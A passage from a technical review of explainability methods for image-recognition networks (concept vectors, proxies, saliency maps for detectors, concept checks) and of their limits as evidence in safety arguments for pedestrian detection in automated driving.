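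The score counts images without measuring the size of the effect, so 0.83 could mean that heads matter a lot or only slightly. The vector may also stand for something else that the head images share, such as skin tones. Kim and colleagues check for this by sorting other images by their similarity to the vector. When they sorted pictures of stripes by the concept "CEO", pinstripes came first. If round traffic signs ranked near the top for "head", the vector would probably stand for roundness.

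They also tested the method where the right answer was roughly known. They wrote captions on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and trained four networks, varying how often the caption was wrong. A network that relies on captions should do badly without them, so its accuracy on photographs without captions showed what it had relied on. The TCAV scores for cabs and cucumbers closely followed this measure. Fifty people then looked at heatmaps made with integrated gradients and SmoothGrad and judged whether the picture or the caption mattered more to a network. They were right 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. However, a caption is an unusually clear-cut concept. A head, for example, is harder to separate from the hair, hats and shoulders around it.

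A medical example is closer to what a safety engineer needs. A network that graded an eye disease often rated mild cases one level too high. The TCAV scores showed that for mild cases it was sensitive to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with the next level up. This plausibly explained the error in terms a doctor could use, and the doctor the researchers consulted wanted the network to give these aneurysms less weight.

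Houben and colleagues do not give concept-based explanation its own section. They mention CAVs twice in passing, in a list of ways to obtain representations and as a possible source of input features for proxies. They do not describe the TCAV score or the comparison with chance. This is a notable gap because they call for a link to human concepts in their conclusion about disentangling, and CAVs provide one without requiring each concept to have its own component.

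### Recovering what a layer has discarded

A layer also discards information. A pedestrian detector should ignore the colour of a coat, but a bad one might also ignore the difference between a child and a litter bin. The version of the survey in the book edited by Fingscheidt and colleagues adds a paragraph on a method for finding out what a layer ignores, and the method has its own chapter in the book. It first appeared in *Making Sense of CNNs* (Rombach, Esser and Ommer, 2020).

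It uses invertible neural networks, whose calculations can run backwards without loss. Let z be the activations of the layer under study. An autoencoder, trained separately, produces a fuller description ẑ of the same image, from which its decoder can rebuild the picture. An invertible network t then extracts from ẑ the part that z lacks:

v = t(ẑ | z)

Training makes v follow a standard normal distribution that is independent of z. The analyst can therefore keep z fixed, draw a random v, run t backwards to get a new ẑ, and decode it into an image. Each draw gives a different image that the layer should represent in the same way. If the coat changes colour between images but the pose stays the same, the layer has kept the pose and discarded the colour. If some images show no person, the layer has discarded the information that a person was present.

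A second invertible network translates ẑ into components for named concepts. It learns each concept from pairs of images that share it, such as two smiling faces. Rombach and colleagues use such labelled pairs because, citing Locatello and colleagues, they note that unsupervised training doesn't reliably find meaningful factors. The analyst can change one concept, run the network backwards, and see how the original model responds to the altered image.

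The main comparison is of image quality at different depths of AlexNet, an image classifier, measured by the Fréchet inception distance, which is lower when generated images are statistically closer to real ones. For a late convolutional layer, the new method scored 23.6 and an earlier method, which rebuilds one image directly from the activations, scored 25.2. At the network's output, the scores were 27.4 and 352.6. The earlier method fails there because so little of the image is left, while the new one fills in what is missing with plausible variations.

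But natural-looking pictures may misrepresent the layer. The method is also designed to produce only images that are likely given the autoencoder's training data, so it excludes adversarial images made to fool the network. If that data had few children in dark raincoats, the pictures would rarely show one, even if the layer confused such children with the background. Rombach and colleagues worked with faces, animals, coloured digits and general photographs, not street scenes.

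### Interpretable proxies

Gesina Schwalbe's part of the survey covers interpretable proxies, simpler models that imitate the network. In her example, a network labels a person as asleep. A rule such as "if the eyes are closed, the person is asleep" can express that the eyes are closed, whereas a heatmap can only mark the eyes. Rules can also combine features and describe their relative positions, for instance that a head is above a torso. Some have the form "at least M of N", such as at least two of head, torso, arms and legs, which would suit pedestrians who are partly hidden.

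The best-known proxy method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), dates from 2016 and usually fits a linear model around one input. For an image x, it looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(x, x′) (f(x′) − g(x′))² + Ω(g)

where f is the network's score, the sum runs over altered copies x′ of the image, π gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original, and Ω penalises complexity. To explain a score for "person", a program divides the image into perhaps 40 patches of similar colour, called superpixels. It greys out random selections of them in 1,000 copies and runs the network on each copy. It then fits a formula that adds up one weight for each visible patch. A large weight on the patch with the legs means that the score tends to fall when the legs are covered.

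LIME needs only the network's outputs, so it also works on a supplier's black-box detector. But when its features are superpixels, LIME, like a heatmap, can give the eyes a large weight but cannot show that they are closed. A sum of separate weights also cannot represent a combination, such as a torso that counts only when there is a head above it. The advantage that Schwalbe describes therefore comes from rules over meaningful features, which not all proxies use.

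Many rule extraction methods use the network's internal structure. DeepRED, for example, turns the connections between neurons into if-then rules and then simplifies them. Other approaches intervene during training. Some require the network to produce a textual explanation along with its answer, and others alternate between a network and a rule learner so that each improves the other.

A proxy can be local, meaning valid only near one example, or global. LIME is local, so explaining 10,000 test images would produce 10,000 small formulas, none of which would describe the whole detector. A global set of rules would do so, but it has to cover far more behaviour.

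### Four criteria and the missing features

The survey lists four quality criteria for proxies:

- Accuracy is how often the proxy itself is right on new examples.
- Fidelity is how closely it matches the network.
- Consistency is whether different training sessions lead to the same result.
- Comprehensibility depends on the number of rules and on how many levels of rules build on one another.

The survey notes that these usually conflict. A more accurate proxy may need more rules, which makes it harder to read.

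Accuracy and fidelity can also conflict, and in safety work this matters more. Suppose a network decides whether each of 1,000 images shows a person and gets 50 wrong. A set of rules gets only 40 of the same images wrong and agrees with the network on 920, a fidelity of 92%. These figures imply that the rules repeat only 5 of the network's 50 errors. An engineer who read the rules to find out why the network misses people would learn almost nothing about the other 45.

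Schwalbe considers proxies far from practical use. Today's networks are so large that global sets of rules become too complex to understand, and she calls for stronger ways of simplifying the rules. Local methods avoid the problem of size, but most use linear models instead of the more expressive rules. The four criteria are also hard to balance because the available measures of interpretability may not be good.

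Schwalbe's most serious caveat concerns the input features. A rule about heads and torsos is readable only if "head" and "torso" are available as features, but a camera supplies pixels, and a detector's output seldom contains such features either. Superpixels are easy to compute, but a patch may not correspond to anything meaningful. For example, it may join a dark trouser leg to the asphalt behind it. CAVs can supply named concepts, but Schwalbe warns that such supervised methods vary in their fidelity, and their errors add to those of the rules. If a rule uses three concepts, and the classifier for each is right 95% of the time with independent errors, all three are right in only about 86% of cases. That figure doesn't include any mismatch between the rule itself and the network.

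## Tests on driving perception and the use of explanations in safety arguments, 2021 to 2026

### Faults nobody is looking for

Testing for a suspected shortcut, such as a pedestrian detector's reliance on zebra crossings, does not require a heatmap. The harder task for an explanation method is revealing a shortcut that nobody has thought of.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested post hoc explanations on shortcuts that they planted themselves. Using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, they added a signal (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. They counted a network as faulty if adding the signal to clean images of other classes switched the prediction to the class trained with the signal more than 85% of the time. In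 a normal network, this happened less than 10% of the time.

When the tag was in the image, the maps marked it. For the hand X-rays, the team used the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images, to compare each map with an ideal one that marks only the tag. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients scored 0.65 to 0.67, and Guided Backpropagation scored 0.81. But the maps of normal networks, which ignored the tag, also scored 0.46 to 0.61, so a map that marks the tag is weak evidence that the network uses it.

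An engineer who doesn't know about the tag may only look at images without it. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of faulty and normal networks on such images and concluded that the maps don't reveal the fault. Their results support this conclusion less clearly than the researchers suggest, because for three of the four methods, the similarity between the two networks' maps on hand X-rays was only 0.35 to 0.39. That is weak on their own scale, so the maps did differ. However, noisy maps tend to score low on this index whatever the network does, and an engineer has no normal network to compare with.

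Their user study provides more direct evidence. Two hundred people, about half of whom had trained a model before, rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The faulty network got a median rating of 4 without explanations and 3 with SmoothGrad, concept scores (TCAV) or a ranking of influential training images, so the explanations made people hesitate but not reject it. When the researchers told participants about possible shortcuts, only TCAV brought the median down to 2. *Explainer Divergence Scores*, also from 2022, is more optimistic, stating in its subtitle that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts.

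Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether a map depends at all on what the network has learned about a cue. They trained networks to tell 4,800 cats from 4,800 dogs in three versions of the data. In the first, 80% of the dog images and 20% of the cat images had a translucent watermark over part of the picture, which made the watermark a useful shortcut. In the second, half the images of each class had the watermark, so it carried no information about the class. The third had no watermarks. Networks trained on the first version learned the shortcut. Their chance of ranking a random dog image above a random cat image fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark was no longer informative.

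The team then applied five attribution methods to the same test images with and without the watermark. In all three groups, pixels in the watermarked area received about twice the average importance when the watermark was there and about the average when it wasn't. The presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this ratio, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been a shortcut or an uninformative addition in training explained at most 3%. An edge filter that uses no network produced similar maps.

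This undermines the best-known success of attribution maps, the discovery that a classifier recognised horses by a source tag. The tag was a shortcut in that case, but when Clark and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) with the same settings as the original study, their maps also highlighted the watermark for networks trained without watermarks. They also reversed the colour encoding, so that dark pixels had high values. The pictures looked the same and the networks performed about as well, but several methods now gave the watermarked area less importance when the watermark was present. For integrated gradients, this fits the method's known tendency to give little importance to pixels close to the baseline.

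The maps may still contain information despite the 3% result, because the team discarded the signs of the attributions, which distinguished trained networks from random ones in the dispute over the sanity checks. A network trained with uninformative watermarks may also have to process them to recognize the animal underneath, in which case assigning them some importance is correct. But neither point helps an engineer decide whether a bright spot indicates a fault.

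A map can also fail when the cue isn't in the image. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a classifier trained on images with a planted patch. When it misclassified an image without the patch, Grad-CAM could not show the cause, so the study traced the error back to pixels in the training images. The zebra-crossing detector would present the same problem if it missed a person away from a crossing, because the map would have no stripes to highlight.

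### Searching many images for a shortcut

Newer methods look for patterns across many images, as the survey did in calling for "aggregated explanations". *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) averages heatmap values over each meaningful region, such as "road" or "sky", and collects the results in tables, which revealed shortcuts that hardly affected accuracy.

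Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, start from the network's mistakes. They break the activations of a late layer into about ten recurring patterns, called concepts, without naming them in advance. For each misclassified image, with activations a, they take a step that would reduce the error L:

a′ = a − d · ∇ₐL

Here d is the size of the step. Suppose the class is "waterbird" and the network has learned to rely on water in the background. For a waterbird that it missed on land, the step should switch the concept "water" on, because the network lacked that support. For a land bird that it mistook for a waterbird, the step should switch "water" off. The score of a concept is

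S = ½ (E_FN + E_FP)

where E_FN is the share of missed birds for which the step switches the concept on, minus the share for which it switches it off, and E_FP is the reverse for the false alarms. Concepts that actually describe the bird should change less consistently.

In bird photographs where the background matched the species 95% of the time, concepts scoring above 0.55 reliably consisted mostly of background. Suppressing the top-ranked concepts, without retraining, raised accuracy on the group of images with the lowest accuracy by up to 17.9 percentage points. On portraits, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the known shortcut was gender, the gain was up to 10.4 points, but the concepts matched gender only loosely. The method of Vitry and colleagues requires labelled images and enough errors to analyse. If a test set shows pedestrians only at crossings, a detector that relies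 on crossings to recognise them will not make the errors that would reveal this.

In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) found similar limits in an older way of aggregating maps, which sorts them into clusters so that an odd cluster stands out. This method struggled with complex features and with datasets where very few images break the shortcut. In their comparison, techniques that use explanations to correct a network generally did better than techniques that don't. Flaws in the explanations matter less when they are used for correction, because the developer can measure whether the network improved.

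Concept scores may also track a shortcut better than pixel maps do. *Hide and Seek* (2026) varied how often a planted shortcut appeared in training and checked whether the importance of the real concepts fell as the network relied more on the shortcut. With the paper's own method, this importance correlated with accuracy without the shortcut at 0.85 on one data set and 0.82 on another. Three versions of another concept method did not track it reliably.

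### From whole images to boxes and segments

Houben and co-authors doubted whether attribution methods would transfer from classification to object detection. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues had already offered one answer, D-RISE, in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020). D-RISE adapts the random masking of *RISE* (2018), which hides random parts of an image many times and weights each mask by the classifier's score for what remains. A detector has no single score because it proposes many boxes, and hiding part of a pedestrian may shift or shrink the box instead of removing it.

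D-RISE therefore measures how well the box to be explained, t, survives each mask. The user typically creates 5,000 masks, each a grid of 16 by 16 cells with about half of them hidden, enlarged to the size of the image and shifted at random. The detector runs on every masked image, and the program compares each box j that it proposes with the target:

s(t, j) = IoU(t, j) × cos(Pₜ, Pⱼ) × Oⱼ

IoU, intersection over union, is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The cosine compares their class probabilities P, and O is the detector's estimate of how likely the box is to contain any object. Because the three factors are multiplied, a box in the right place with the wrong class scores low. If the best box under one mask has an overlap of 0.8, a class similarity of 0.9 and an O of 0.5, the mask gets a weight of 0.36. The map is the sum of all the weighted masks.

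The most useful feature for safety work is that the target doesn't have to come from the detector. An engineer can draw a box around a pedestrian the detector missed and see which parts of the image support a detection there. When Petsiuk and colleagues did this for a missed backpack, the map marked its straps, which suggests that the detector had picked up a relevant feature but lost the object at a later step. A blank map would suggest that it had never learned the feature.

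They also planted a shortcut by putting a blue dot at the corner of every box around a fire hydrant in the training images. When they later moved the dot, the detector reported a hydrant where there was only background, and the map correctly highlighted the dot. An average of the maps for all hydrants showed a bright corner, from which someone who didn't know about the dot might have suspected a problem. The researchers already knew about it, however, and they call their analysis retrospective.

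On a data-centre graphics card, D-RISE took about 70 seconds per image with one common detector and 170 with another, so it is suited to laboratory use. A 2024 study of industrial applications, *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models*, adapted D-RISE to the newer detector YOLOv8.

A heatmap for a predicted box or segment is often of little use to an engineer, because it mostly resembles the box or segment. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2022), in *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*, address this with L-CRP, which splits the heatmap by internal feature. It passes relevance backwards as LRP does, but at a chosen layer it keeps only the share that went through one channel (one of the layer's feature maps), which produces a separate heatmap for that channel. It also shows example images for which the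 channel was especially relevant, so a person can guess what the channel represents.

In one image, a network segmented a horse partly by using a channel that responded to vertical bars, and that channel's heatmap highlighted a hurdle next to the horse. An ordinary heatmap would have shown only that some pixels outside the horse mattered. Dreyer and colleagues give each channel a context score, which measures how much of its relevance lies outside the labelled object. A program can use this score to list the channels that depend on background, and an engineer can check them by changing the image. One of the networks in the study segmented street scenes from Cityscapes. However, the method treats each channel as one concept, and a channel can mix several.

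Researchers have since applied similar ideas to transformers, a newer type of network that relates all parts of an image to one another. *BlueGlass* (2025) breaks the activations of the detector Grounding DINO into units, only a few of which are active at a time. People looked at the 64 detections that activated each unit most. One unit responded strongly to hands and appeared to encode a spurious correlation. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) works without human inspection. It flags features that strongly influence a class but rarely occur with it in unbiased images, and gives examples for the classes "freight car" and "hummingbird". Both papers show that the analysis is possible for transformers, but because they used general photographs, they do not show that it finds the faults that matter on a road.

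### Concept checks on pedestrian detectors

The survey's own circle worked more directly on pedestrians. Gesina Schwalbe and colleagues developed a check in 2022 that combines concepts with logic, and she outlines it in a talk. As Schwalbe (2023), in *Methods for the Safety Assurance of Perception DNNs in AD*, presents it, the rule for every pixel p is

F(p) = isHead(p) → isPerson(p)

The rule is that wherever there is a head, there must be a person. The network already predicts "person", and concept analysis of its inner layers supplies "head". The engineer evaluates the rule on new images, and a violation means the network detected a head in its inner layers but didn't predict a person there. Unlike a heatmap, this check gives a definite result that a program can count over a whole test set, and nobody has to label the people in the new images.

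However, the rule can't catch every missed pedestrian. An "if … then" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so the rule reports no problem when the network registers neither the head nor the person. Suppose a network misses 50 pedestrians but its inner layers register the heads of 30. The check flags those 30 and passes the other 20. Both outputs come from the same network, so a condition that hides the person is likely to hide the head too. The check can also raise a false alarm if the concept classifier mistakes a round sign for a head.

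Another option is to build the concepts into the detector. Patrick Feifel, a co-author of the survey, did this in his Oldenburg dissertation, *Inherent Interpretability for Safe Pedestrian Detection with Deep Neural Networks* (2025). He changed both the architecture and the training objective so that the detector represents body parts as vectors. Training pulls the activations for the same body part together and pushes those for different parts apart. When the detector detects a pedestrian, an engineer can see which body parts it found by checking how closely the activations match each vector.

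This avoids a weakness of concept activation vectors, which an analyst fits to an already trained network that may not use the concept at all. Feifel also built ordinary detectors as a baseline and reports that the interpretable ones achieved state-of-the-art performance, so by his account interpretability didn't reduce accuracy. He trained the concept-based detector on labelled synthetic images and unlabelled real ones, and it adapted successfully to real scenes.

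Feifel concludes that inherent interpretability enables a safety argument. It does help, because a reviewer can check whether the detector found legs where there are legs. But a match with the vector for "leg" shows only that the activations resemble those for legs in training. A narrow post might produce similar activations, and reviewers would have to test the detector on posts to find out.

### Explanations as evidence for an assessor

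Engineers who use an explanation to find a fault can check the explanation with a further test, and they lose some time if it is wrong. An assessor has to know how many faults remain, and can't work that out from a list of faults already found.

In simple cases, statistics can show how many tests are needed to support a claim about a detector's miss rate. If a detector misses each pedestrian with probability p, the chance of no misses in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that p is below 1 in 10,000, this chance must be below 0.05 when p is 1 in 10,000, which requires testing about 30,000 pedestrians without a miss. Heatmaps aren't part of this calculation, but they could help indirectly, for example by revealing a kind of situation that the test cases should include.

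The book edited by Fingscheidt and colleagues contains a proposal for such an assurance case that counts explanations as evidence. It sorts evidence into four categories: measured failure rates, evaluations of specific weaknesses, controls during design and controls during operation. Explainability is one of the properties to evaluate in the second category and a design measure in the third. But the worked example for the second category is brittleness, measured by performance on corrupted images, and the proposal gives no metric or threshold for explainability. According to the proposal, explaining single decisions, for instance after an accident, is not enough, and developers need to understand the network's behaviour over a huge set of test inputs.

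The proposal illustrates this with visual analytics. An analyst plotted each pedestrian's size in the image against how well the network had detected them. The network generally detected larger pedestrians better, so she selected the large ones it had detected poorly. Some of them were riding bicycles, and she could then investigate whether the network was weak on cyclists. This is a good example of finding faults without an attribution map. According to the chapter, developers still have to turn such insights into evidence for an assurance case.

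In her 2023 talk, Schwalbe sets three conditions for a method that produces evidence. It must be appropriate, meaning that in theory it measures what the argument needs; it must be known to work; and it must be applicable and correctly applied. She lists heatmaps under "plausibility checks", a modest role. She also notes that a safety case may contain qualitative arguments as well as statistical ones, so explanations can be admissible without producing a failure rate.

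The condition "known to work" is the hardest for explanations to meet, and it matters most when a method finds nothing. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a detector has a serious shortcut, and that a method never raises a false alarm. If the method catches half of all shortcuts, a clean result lowers the chance to 11%. If it catches one in ten, a clean result lowers the chance only to 18%. The assessor therefore needs a measured catch rate for faults similar to those expected on the road. The experiments with tags and watermarks are the closest to such a measurement, but they used X-rays and images of pets. Correct application is also demanding. Adebayo and colleagues advise that, to confirm a suspected shortcut, the user needs images that contain it and must compute the map for the class it belongs to, so the user must already know what to look for.

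Despite progress on these methods, Abrecht and colleagues still list incomprehensibility among their fourteen concerns and say that it limits developers to "mostly statistical tests of a black box". They attribute the incomprehensibility to unintelligible features and to the large number of neurons and non-linear steps between those features and the output. They add that two networks can score equally well and have completely different weaknesses, which is a reason to want more than a score. They also ask whether an evaluation measures the concern it is meant to address, which is similar to Schwalbe's condition that a method be appropriate.

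The standards set the goal but largely leave the choice of methods to developers. ISO 21448, the full standard that followed the 2019 specification on the safety of the intended functionality, requires developers to show that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable and to keep monitoring the system in operation. Abrecht and colleagues also read it as requiring developers to understand the function's weaknesses. Explanations could help developers understand those weaknesses, but showing that the remaining risk is acceptable requires evidence about faults that nobody has found. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on AI safety in road vehicles, was still in preparation when Abrecht and colleagues wrote, and they say the concept of safety concerns had already inspired it.

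As of late 2025, Feifel saw no conclusive and widely accepted safety argument for automated driving. The value of explanations is also uncertain outside driving. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey methods for studying the internal mechanisms of neural networks and ask whether understanding a model makes it safer. They write that it isn't clear whether current methods are suitable and sufficient for the crucial failures that behavioural tests handle poorly, and they list false confidence from a partial or incorrect understanding as a risk.
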